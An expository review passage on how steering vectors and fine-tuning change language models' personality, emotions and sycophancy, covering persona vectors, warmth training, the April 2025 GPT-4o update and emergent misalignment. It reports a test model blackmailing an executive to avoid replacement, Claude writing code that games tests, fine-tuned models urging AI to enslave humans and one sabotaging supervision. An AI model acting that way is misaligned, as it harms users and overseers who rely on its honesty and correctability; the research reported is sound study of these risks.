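Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the whole procedure in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. They focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), and also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism (Anthropic, *Persona vectors*, 2025). They used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the evil vector made a model talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user.

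Feng and colleagues reused this procedure, in which a strong language model reads a short description of a trait and writes five pairs of opposite instructions, 40 questions and a scoring guide. Half the questions are used to build the vector and the other half to test it. Another model then scores the trait in each answer from 0 to 100.

### Losing general ability

Chen's team fine-tuned models on flawed data, such as wrong answers to maths problems, which made them more evil, more sycophantic and more inclined to invent facts. Subtracting the matching vector afterwards reversed these changes, but it also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. (Using the vectors during training instead did much less damage.)

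How much ability a model loses seems to depend on the model and the trait. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) steered several models up and down on each Big Five trait and gave them 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a test of reasoning. Llama-3-8B scored 84% without steering and between 78% and 86% with it. Ministral-8B fell from 83% to 75% when steered to be more agreeable, and to 74% when steered to be more neurotic. Chance could explain differences of two or three points, but probably not Ministral's drops of eight and nine.

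Feng and colleagues found almost no change in MMLU scores, but this is weak evidence that steering is harmless, because their system set the steering strength for each question and used strengths near zero on MMLU.

Steering can also affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. When Feng's team tried to trick Qwen into unsafe answers, they succeeded 25% of the time without steering, 30% with a vector for inventiveness and 21% with one for nervousness. These differences are modest, and chance may account for some of them. If they are real, making a model more inventive would also make it slightly less safe.

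### Making the vectors perpendicular

Researchers measure the overlap between two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues built a vector for each Big Five trait from 5,000 examples of text high in the trait and 5,000 low in it. Extraversion and openness overlap most, with a cosine of 0.68. Agreeableness and neuroticism have a cosine of −0.55, and conscientiousness and extraversion are almost perpendicular, at 0.04. The average cosine, ignoring sign, is 0.39.

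One remedy is to remove the overlap. If both vectors have length 1, subtracting 0.68 times the openness vector from the extraversion vector leaves a vector perpendicular to openness. This vector keeps 1 − 0.68², or 54%, of the original push towards extraversion. The same formula gives a breeder's response when one trait is held fixed.

When the team made all five vectors perpendicular, steering became much weaker, so they separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They suspect that traits share structure the model needs to write sensibly, and that removing it pushes the activations into a range where the model no longer responds properly.

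Three members of that team, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), then tested how separating the trait vectors affects behaviour. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, they steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down on each trait, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for Llama after they had made the vectors fully perpendicular. Each figure is the score with upward steering minus the score with downward steering, so it can be at most 4.

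| Vector added | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | **2.9** | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 | **2.9** | −1.1 | 2.6 | −2.0 |
| Extraversion | 1.9 | −0.4 | **3.0** | 1.3 | −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | **3.7** | −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | −1.4 | −2.5 | −1.6 | −3.1 | **3.3** |

The intended changes, in bold, average 3.1 points and the side effects average 2.2. The openness vector changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. Separation hardly helped, since each vector's largest side effect averaged 3.1 points before it and 2.9 after.

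Ministral gave similar results for four of the traits, but not for neuroticism. After separation, its neuroticism vector left neuroticism almost unchanged and lowered extraversion by 1.1 points, so a designer trying to adjust neuroticism could change extraversion instead.

This time full separation didn't weaken steering much. The intended changes in Llama were 2.9 to 3.3 points before separation and 2.9 to 3.7 after it. But the writing became less fluent. When extraversion was steered upward, fluency fell from 4.9 to 3.8 out of 5, although the 4.9 comes from the 2025 study, so other differences between the two experiments may have contributed. For openness, fluency fell about as far when the team removed only part of the overlap as when they removed all of it, which also suggests that separation isn't the whole cause.

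One method of separating the vectors gave cleaner results. It goes through them in order and removes from each one any overlap with those before it. In Llama, side effects then averaged 1.6 points, compared with intended changes of about 3.0. The conscientiousness vector moved openness, agreeableness and neuroticism by 0.2 points at most, though it still moved extraversion by 2.3. However, steering "up" with this vector made the model less conscientious, and the extraversion vector was also reversed. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that this method destroys the vectors' meaning. That seems too harsh in these two cases, since a designer could correct a reversed vector by changing its sign.

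### Why perpendicular vectors still move other traits

Two perpendicular vectors can affect the same behaviour because the layers after the steering point combine the activations. For example, a model might have only two activations, with an extraversion vector of (1, 0) and an agreeableness vector of (0, 1). If its agreeableness score rises by 0.6 for every unit added to the first activation and by 0.8 for every unit added to the second, adding the extraversion vector raises agreeableness by 0.6.

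To keep agreeableness unchanged, the designer needs a vector perpendicular to the pattern of sensitivities, (0.6, 0.8). One such vector is (0.8, −0.6), because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The designer has to fill in the sensitivity matrix by steering the model and measuring what happens, because comparing trait vectors with each other can't identify this vector.

The table above is a matrix of this kind, turned on its side. If its effects were linear, a designer could raise extraversion without changing openness by adding the extraversion vector and subtracting 0.65 of the openness vector:

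openness: 1.88 − 0.65 × 2.90 ≈ 0

extraversion: 3.00 − 0.65 × 3.00 ≈ 1.1.

The correction removes nearly two thirds of the intended effect. It also lowers conscientiousness by 1.6 points, more than it raises extraversion, so the designer would need the other three vectors too. The effects are also unlikely to be linear over so large a range.

### A more hopeful result

Feng and colleagues concluded that personality vectors are "approximately orthogonal", meaning roughly perpendicular, and that a designer can add them like ordinary numbers. They built ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait. In their main test, they held the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the compassion vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85 to 98 out of 100, while extraversion rose only from 84 to 86.

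They also looked for expected side effects between nervousness and carelessness, whose vectors have a cosine of 0.60. At strength 2, the nervous vector raised nervousness by 84 points and carelessness by 15, a side effect less than a fifth the size of the intended effect.

Side effects also added up. At strength 1, the inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the nervous vector raised it by 7.7. Carelessness started at 2.8, so adding both increases gives 11.2, which is exactly what the team measured when the two vectors were combined. If this held in general, a designer could measure each vector once and predict the effects of every combination. Byrnes doubts that this would work for human drives. However, the team's result here covers a single combination, and its side effects were small.

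### How both results can be true

Feng and colleagues report cosines of 0.75 between calm and dependable and 0.64 between outgoing and careless, so their vectors overlap about as much as Bhandari's. "Approximately orthogonal" overstates how separate they are. The researchers disagree about how much the overlap affects behaviour.

The choice of traits explains part of the difference, since some pairs overlap much more than others. But both teams tested how an agreeableness vector affects extraversion. Extraversion moved about 11% as far as agreeableness in Feng's experiment and 67% as far in Bhandari's experiment on Llama.

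A more important difference is how far each team moved the trait. Qwen already scored 91 for agreeableness with the outgoing vector alone, and Feng's team made it a little more or less agreeable. Bhandari's team compared a very disagreeable version of Llama with a very agreeable one. The 2025 study includes examples of these extremes. When researchers asked about a friend who arrived late to help with a move, the disagreeable Llama complained about him and added, "I don't need anyone's help." The answer is unsociable and upset as well as unkind. When steered against conscientiousness, the model responded to a question about writing an essay with a rant about video games, a stupid test and being certain to fail, which sounds neurotic as well as careless.

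Steering a model slightly away from its usual manner may therefore leave its other traits mostly unchanged, while steering it far away may bring out a whole unhappy personality. Feng's nervous vector is a partial exception, since it made a large change with a modest side effect.

A five-point scale also makes strong steering look less selective than it is. Suppose each unit of steering raises the intended trait by 1 point and another trait by 0.5. If both traits start at 1, four units raise the first to 5 and the second to 3. Another four units raise the second to 5, but the first can't go any higher. The side effect now looks as large as the intended effect.

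The choice of questions may also affect the results. In Bhandari's tables, nearly all the results are multiples of an eighth for extraversion steering, a ninth for conscientiousness steering, and a tenth for openness steering. A standard Big Five questionnaire has eight, nine, and ten questions on those traits, respectively. The judge therefore seems to have scored all five traits using only answers to questions about the steered trait. An answer about tidiness contains little evidence about openness, so the judge may have relied on its general impression to score openness.

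### Cleaner directions that steer less

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* also found nearly perpendicular trait directions, using a different method. A model answered a 50-item questionnaire in the role of each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, which gave every character a score on each trait. The researchers then used regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted the scores for each trait. A difference of averages includes anything that sets outgoing characters apart, such as being adventurous. Regression gives more weight to whatever predicts the trait itself, which may be why these directions overlapped so little.

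The directions were good at detecting traits but poor at changing them. A character description in the prompt overrode them, and they made little visible difference to open-ended answers. Yap's direction for risk also predicted behaviour well but was poor at controlling it. A designer may therefore not be able to adjust a trait using a direction that identifies it cleanly.

One possible reason is that a person can be extraverted in many ways. A vector averaged over hundreds of characters may not match how the model represents any one of them. Byrnes makes a similar point about people, who can be equally sociable for different reasons. If the same trait takes a different form in each character a model plays, a vector that works for one may do little for another, and a designer would have to repeat the tests for each.

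### Less flattery or less agreement?

Sycophancy is a good test of whether a vector changes the intended trait, because researchers can check an answer against the facts. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers presented a model with both sides of a question and recorded how often it agreed with each. On matters of opinion where both sides were reasonable, steering against sycophancy seemed to reduce it, cutting agreement with one side by 92% and with the other by 75%.

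But the same steering made the model 20% less likely to agree with well-established facts, including that the Earth is round and that vaccines don't cause autism. No gain in accuracy offset this loss, because the model had already rejected the false versions nearly every time. The vector had reduced agreement in general, so the model would have seemed more honest to an experimenter who tested it only on mistaken users.

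Vectors for other traits can reduce sycophancy too. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that adding vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, made models less sycophantic, although those vectors weren't built to target sycophancy. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) reports that, in several very small models, the sycophancy vector was closest in angle to the one for extraversion. This result is preliminary, and the experiment didn't test whether making a model more outgoing also makes it flatter people.

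### Steering an emotion in Claude

Most of these experiments scored a model's manner. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) also measured what a model did. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much more capable than the small models in the personality studies.

The team asked Claude to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text, so that the vectors would contain less unrelated material. The vectors are patterns the model uses to represent emotions, whether its own character's or someone else's, and the team doesn't claim that Claude feels anything.

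Similar emotions had similar vectors. The vectors differed mainly in whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant, which accounted for 26% of the variation. A second dimension, which roughly separated intense emotions from quiet ones, accounted for another 15%. Steering along one emotion vector therefore partly steers along many others, although well over half of the variation lies outside these two dimensions.

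Steering changed the model's preferences. The team had Claude choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average. If two activities had been equally popular, Claude would then choose the steered one 77% of the time. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points, so Claude would choose the steered activity only 15% of the time.

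The most serious side effects appeared in a test for blackmail. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a test in which the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The released version rarely does this.

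Reducing the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, as if hesitation had been holding the model back. Adding the "calm" vector had the opposite effect, which is surprising because most people would consider being calm and not being nervous nearly the same. Feng's nervous vector also made Qwen slightly harder to trick into unsafe answers. A designer who wants a more relaxed assistant should therefore test both adding calm and reducing nervousness.

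Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. If the designer had measured only the blackmail rate, strong anger might have looked safer than moderate anger.

The team saw a similar pattern in programming tasks that could not be solved honestly. The "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to cheat by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem, and the "calm" vector made it less likely. Removing calm led to outbursts in capital letters. But with the "desperate" vector, Claude sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so scoring only the emotional tone of the text would have missed the change in behavior.

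Steering Claude towards calm reduces blackmail, but steering towards pleasant emotions such as happy, loving and calm also made it more sycophantic. Steering away from them made it harsher.

The intensity of an emotion also seems to matter in smaller models. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* reports that raising it in three of them increased sycophancy and made the models refuse fewer requests. Calm is a low-intensity emotion, so this doesn't quite match the result for Claude, unless its pleasantness matters more than its low intensity. A designer probably can't assume that a side effect measured in one model will go in the same direction in another.

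The "desperate" vector became active when Claude read a desperate email from the executive, and again when Claude was deciding what to do itself. If the model uses one vector for both, adding or removing it could change how the model understands other people's emotions as well as how it acts, though nobody has measured this. Byrnes similarly worries that a brainlike AI without spite might not recognise it in humans.

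### Where the links come from

Some of the links may come from the judges. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more agreeable (correlation 0.47) and more empathetic (0.32). If a model judge makes the same associations, it may score a model as more agreeable whenever that model flatters someone. In most of Bhandari's results, desirable traits rose and fell together, as we would expect from a judge that liked some answers and disliked others. But the conscientiousness vector lowered Llama's extraversion by 1.1 points, so the judge's general impression can't be the whole explanation.

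Feng and colleagues checked their judge against three human experts on 200 answers and found an average correlation of 0.91. However, they compared scores only for the trait that each vector was meant to change. This shows that the judge can detect carelessness, but not that it can tell carelessness from nervousness. Blackmail and cheating are easier to count, so the results for Claude are better evidence that steering one thing changes another.

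Human writing is a second likely source. Feng's team attributes the overlap between calm and dependable to a stereotype, because texts often describe calm people as steady and reliable. Banning certain words from the examples used to build a vector wouldn't remove such associations. Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors from stories in which Claude was told not to use the emotion's name or its synonyms. But *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that simple averages of word meanings, without a language model, could still identify the emotions in stories written under the same rule. A story about fear still contains dark corridors and pounding hearts. This casts doubt on some of the evidence that Claude has concepts of emotions beyond their vocabulary, but not on the results Sofroniew's team got by steering it.

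Steering one trait could also affect another by changing which words the model tends to use. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* proposes this to explain why emotion steering changes refusals. If a model usually begins a refusal with a subdued word such as "sorry", steering towards excitement makes that word less likely, and the model may then comply. The change would be weak evidence about how willing the model is to do harm.

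A brainlike agent that had never imitated human text wouldn't inherit these stereotypes or habits of wording, so some side effects would probably be weaker in it than in the personality studies.

The third source, shared internal features, would be harder for a brainlike agent to avoid. A network is more efficient if it represents danger or urgency once and uses the result in many decisions, but any trait that depends on such a feature will change with it. The agent might learn such features from its own rewards. If repeated failure taught it that honest methods no longer earned rewards, one internal signal that nothing was working could come to control both how hard it tried and whether it cheated. Suppressing that signal might make the agent more honest, but also slower to notice that its plan had failed.

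## What else changes when a model is trained to be warmer or to follow one habit?

Fine-tuning makes lasting changes to a model, so it resembles raising an agent with different rewards more closely than activation steering does. The resemblance is only partial, because a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human text before fine-tuning starts, whereas a new reward weight would shape a brainlike agent from its first day.

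### Training five models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmer models are less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, making them warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

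The team scored warmth by using GPT-2, an older model, to estimate how much more likely an answer was after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes. Human raters agreed that the answers had become warmer.

The test questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and disinformation. The original models got 4% to 35% of them wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The study's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on plain questions was 7.4.

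The researchers also extended each question with a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or how much was at stake. In some versions the user also suggested a wrong answer.

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
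| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

(The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points.) In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat. Users' anger and happiness made no clear difference to the gap, so the warm models seem to have been less likely to contradict people when they needed comfort.

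### Is warmth itself the cause?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, which is good evidence against general damage. The comparison is a little less exact for GPT-4o because its cold version needed a lower learning rate than its warm one. The team used identical settings for both versions of the other two models.

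Warm answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained more errors. Controlling for length reduced the warmth effect only slightly, from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only these tests would have concluded that four of the five models had changed in nothing but tone.

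It is less clear whether the training examples taught only warmth. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for rewriting the answers. These call for empathy, reassurance and a relaxed style, but also for "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings. Validating a feeling is different from validating a belief, but a model could easily learn both from the same sentences. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals, so some rewrites may have softened a fact without their noticing.

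Three of the models became less accurate even when they got the same instructions in a prompt, without training, though the effect was smaller and less consistent. A prompt doesn't change any weights, so some link between warmth and agreement must already have been in the models or in the wording of the instructions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public when OpenAI changed the rewards for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory.

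The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The account gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. But the explanation is plausible, and it doesn't require the rewards to interact in any complicated way. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 10 points and a flattering one 6, while a new signal gives them 3 and 9. With a weight of 0.4 on the new signal, honesty wins:

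honest: 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 11.2

flattering: 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6.

If the designer adds a second new signal with the same scores and weight, flattery scores higher, 13.2 to 12.4, even though each signal would have passed a test on its own.

None of the OpenAI tests that could have stopped the release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users went well, but its results relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to improve. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

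The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A user who clicks a button to approve a pleasant answer right after reading it hasn't yet acted on the advice, and the click still counts in the answer's favour if the advice turns out badly a week later.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

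Warmth and flattery are closely related, but the most surprising side effects of fine-tuning have come from habits with no obvious connection to the traits that changed. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe a finding they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned the habit and wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks.

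The retrained GPT-4o also became hostile in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave harmful advice and praised Nazi ideology. On eight questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate reached about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

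Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% figure comes from eight questions the team had picked for the interesting answers they produced. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user had asked for security flaws, for example to teach a class. Models trained on these conversations did not become broadly hostile, so the effect depends on whether the user wanted the flaws as well as on the code itself.

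As another control, the team trained some models to comply with harmful requests. These models complied but weren't hostile in ordinary conversation. The models trained on insecure code mostly refused explicit harmful requests, so they, like the warm models, could have passed a test of refusals, but they volunteered harmful ideas when nobody had asked.

The format of a prompt also affects how hostile the answers are. The insecure models gave more hostile answers when they had to answer in a code-like format. In another experiment, the team trained models on number sequences written by an AI that had been instructed to be evil. The sequences included many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The resulting models were most hostile when the question had the same layout as the training examples. An experimenter who tests a model only in ordinary conversation could therefore underestimate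 a side effect.

### Looking for the character inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause. They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code, since training the model to give wrong advice about health, law, money or car maintenance also made it hostile. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

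The team used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed. This second network learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features, chosen here from a list of 2.1 million. Each feature is a direction in the activations, like a trait vector, but nobody has to decide beforehand which trait to look for. The team compared the features before and after the bad training and picked the 1,000 that had grown most. They then steered the model with each one to find those that produced hostile answers.

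The broad change in the model was a mixture of several characters. The strongest feature, named the "toxic persona", responds most in ordinary text to the words of morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o hostile, and subtracting it made the hostile models behave better. Several of the other strong features represented sarcasm, including one for deliberately terrible advice. The toxic feature led to more suggestions to break the law but didn't increase factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did.

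Bad training also weakens the model's usual character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the features that had weakened most. One was active at the start of every answer. Restoring it brought hostile answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. But several of the features that best restored good behaviour had little effect when the researchers removed them from a model that wasn't misaligned. These features seem to protect against hostility, but losing them isn't enough to cause it.

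Other researchers have found similar features in smaller models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four such models on subtly harmful advice, and the models then gave hostile answers 17–35% of the time. In one model, steering with a single feature raised the rate to 62%, higher than training had. But such features are hard to identify from their descriptions. The team chose about 30 promising ones per model, and only a fifth caused hostility.

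### When the effect doesn't appear

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models, training each twice. Only two models, both among the largest with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. Models that behaved best at first tended to deteriorate most, although they may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

Smaller models can still become hostile. All four of Vetter's models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and all became hostile after training on harmful advice. Insecure code may be a weaker way to produce the effect. The two teams also measured it differently. Schreiber and Goldstein asked models to finish sentences, and compared the results with those of models trained on secure code. When finishing a sentence about what the writer would do after a friend's betrayal, the model trained on secure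 code wrote about ending the friendship, and the one trained on insecure code wrote about going after the friend with a gun.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, hostility usually came late, and models had learned on average 93% of the coding habit before their other behaviour measurably changed. Betley and colleagues had concluded from one 32-billion-parameter model that the habit and the hostility were too closely linked for stopping training early to be a simple remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein tested more models, but in two of their seven cases of misalignment, the model had learned only 75% and 87% of the habit before its other behaviour measurably changed.

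How a model behaves after fine-tuning may also depend on finer details of its starting point. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could partly predict how well it would behave on them afterwards. If this holds up, designers could get some warning of which side effects to expect before they change a model.

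Wang and colleagues reported that 120 examples of secure code were enough to make a hostile model behave well again, which suggested that the bad character was superficial. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an equally quick recovery in a different model, but then noticed that their good examples were much longer than their bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the quick recovery disappeared. They studied only one model, but their result is a reason to distrust any comparison in which the two sets of examples differ in more than the intended trait.

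The rates are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that they shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers or the same judge uses a different cut-off. The usual measure also doesn't separate hostility from a general loss of ability.

### Two explanations

Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. One explanation is based on the many kinds of people that a language model learns to imitate. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the assistant people talk to is one of these characters, and that each training example is evidence about who that character is. A programmer who hides flaws in a customer's code is probably not a decent person, so training on such code makes the model more likely to write like a malicious character on any subject.

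We can put numbers on this. Suppose the model starts out treating the assistant as an honest programmer with probability 99% and a saboteur with probability 1%. An honest programmer leaves an unmentioned security flaw in 1% of tasks, and a saboteur in 50%. After one flawed answer, the probability of a saboteur is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%,

and after two it is 96%. But if the user asks for flawed code, both characters would write it every time. The answer then reveals nothing about which one is writing, and the probability stays at 1%. This matches the control in which users asked for the flaws.

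The other explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that the training may have rewarded more than the designer intended. Every insecure answer contained flawed code and also harmed someone who didn't suspect it. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for each such answer and learns one weight for each of these two properties. Because they always occur together, a simple learning rule that starts both weights at zero gives each of them 0.5. The agent then predicts half a point for harming an unsuspecting person in any setting, such as by giving bad medical advice. When the user asks for the flaws, the answer doesn't harm an unsuspecting person, so flawed code gets the whole point and the agent doesn't learn to predict any reward for bad medical advice.

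Both explanations therefore predict the result of that control, and we have to look elsewhere to tell them apart.

The content of the hostile answers favours the first explanation. A reward for secretly harming users might lead to bad medical advice, but it would not explain why a model says that AI should enslave humans, which sounds like a film villain. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering. The only feedback was a score for each answer, yet these models became hostile too, and some mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the details of the character must have come from what the models had already learned.

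Schreiber and Goldstein cite further support from a study that involved no training. A few examples of bad medical or security advice in a prompt produced hostile answers 2–17% of the time, although examples of insecure code had no effect. Marks and colleagues mention a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds. The model then also said that the United States has 38 states, as was true in the late nineteenth century, although its training had not rewarded that answer.

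The first explanation accounts less well for the timing. In the calculation above, two flawed answers are enough to identify a saboteur, yet Schreiber and Goldstein's models had been trained on roughly a thousand before the first model changed. But the character may build up before it shows. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while their tests for hostility still gave a score of zero.

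To test the idea another way, Vetter and colleagues collected web pages that strongly activated the features behind the hostility, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably make models hostile, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material did. This is consistent with the inferred-character explanation, because only the answers, written in the assistant's own voice, are evidence that the assistant itself is a villain. But the AI's phrasing could also be responsible, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

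The second explanation is the natural one for the flattering GPT-4o update. If people click thumbs-up more often when a model agrees with them, training on those clicks rewards agreement directly. Both explanations probably apply to the warm models. Their training examples praised and validated people, and human writing has many kind characters who tell white lies. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the link may come from human conversations, or from earlier training in which human raters preferred warmth to accuracy.

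### An agent that learned its character from rewards

The first explanation requires a model that has already learned to imitate many characters. A brainlike agent would not have learned any at the start. It might read about villains and learn to predict what they do, but knowing how a villain talks wouldn't make it rewarding to talk like one. If its owner rewarded it for sloppy welding, we would have little reason to expect it to start talking about enslaving humanity.

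A weaker version of the effect could still arise through the agent's self-image. If an agent was honest partly out of pride, which Byrnes traces to the desire for approval, it might find a second lie easier because after the first it could no longer think of itself as honest. This is speculation, and experiments on language models can't test it, because their self-descriptions come from human writing too.

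The second explanation would apply in full, since such an agent learns from rewards. A designer who wanted a more comforting robot might reward it whenever a sad person cheered up. Agreeing with people cheers them up, so the robot would learn to agree, even if it had never read about white lies. An innate sympathy drive could also lead it to learn this, without any reward from the designer.

The agent might have one advantage over GPT-4o, which is that it would still be there when the bad advice came back to its user. Suppose that agreeing with a mistaken friend earns 4 points now and costs 3 in ten days, when the friend finds out, while correcting him earns 1 now and 2 in ten days. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the totals are

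agree: 4 − 0.90 × 3 ≈ 1.3

correct: 1 + 0.90 × 2 ≈ 2.8.

With a discount factor of 0.9, agreeing wins by about 3.0 to 1.7. Patience can therefore keep the agent honest, but only if the friend finds out and the agent connects his anger with what it said ten days earlier.

The side effects of a bad habit would probably also be harder to notice in an AI with no stock of villains to imitate. Wang and colleagues describe a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored zero on their main test for hostility, but it deceived people more often and was more likely to sabotage supervision. A brainlike agent that had learned that cheating works might do the same without any sign of it in its manner.

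## Can the side effects be reduced?

Engineers have tried several ways of changing one trait in a language model without disturbing the rest. Some of these methods would carry over to a brainlike agent better than others.

### Keeping a trait out of the weights

Chen's team found that subtracting a persona vector after fine-tuning made their models less capable, so they tried adding the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Anthropic compares this method, called preventative steering, to a vaccine. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model reproduces the training examples. If reproducing flawed examples takes one extra unit of sycophancy and the vector already supplies it, the weights don't have to change. Removing the vector then removes the extra sycophancy. If the vector supplies only 0.6 units, fine-tuning changes the weights to supply the other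 0.4, which remains after the vector is removed.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, which raised its accuracy on those facts from 6% to 93%. The training also made the model invent more facts, perhaps because new facts and inventions both require it to state something that nothing in its earlier training supports. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training brought invention back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% and general knowledge also declined. Adding the vector during training, which is preventative steering, reduced invention just as much and left general knowledge intact, but accuracy on the new facts was 79%, 14 points lower than without steering.

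When the training data had no flaws, prevention pushed sycophancy and hallucination below their usual levels, almost to zero. This was probably because the weights learned to cancel a vector that the examples didn't require. To keep a trait at its usual level, a designer has to match the vector's strength to the data.

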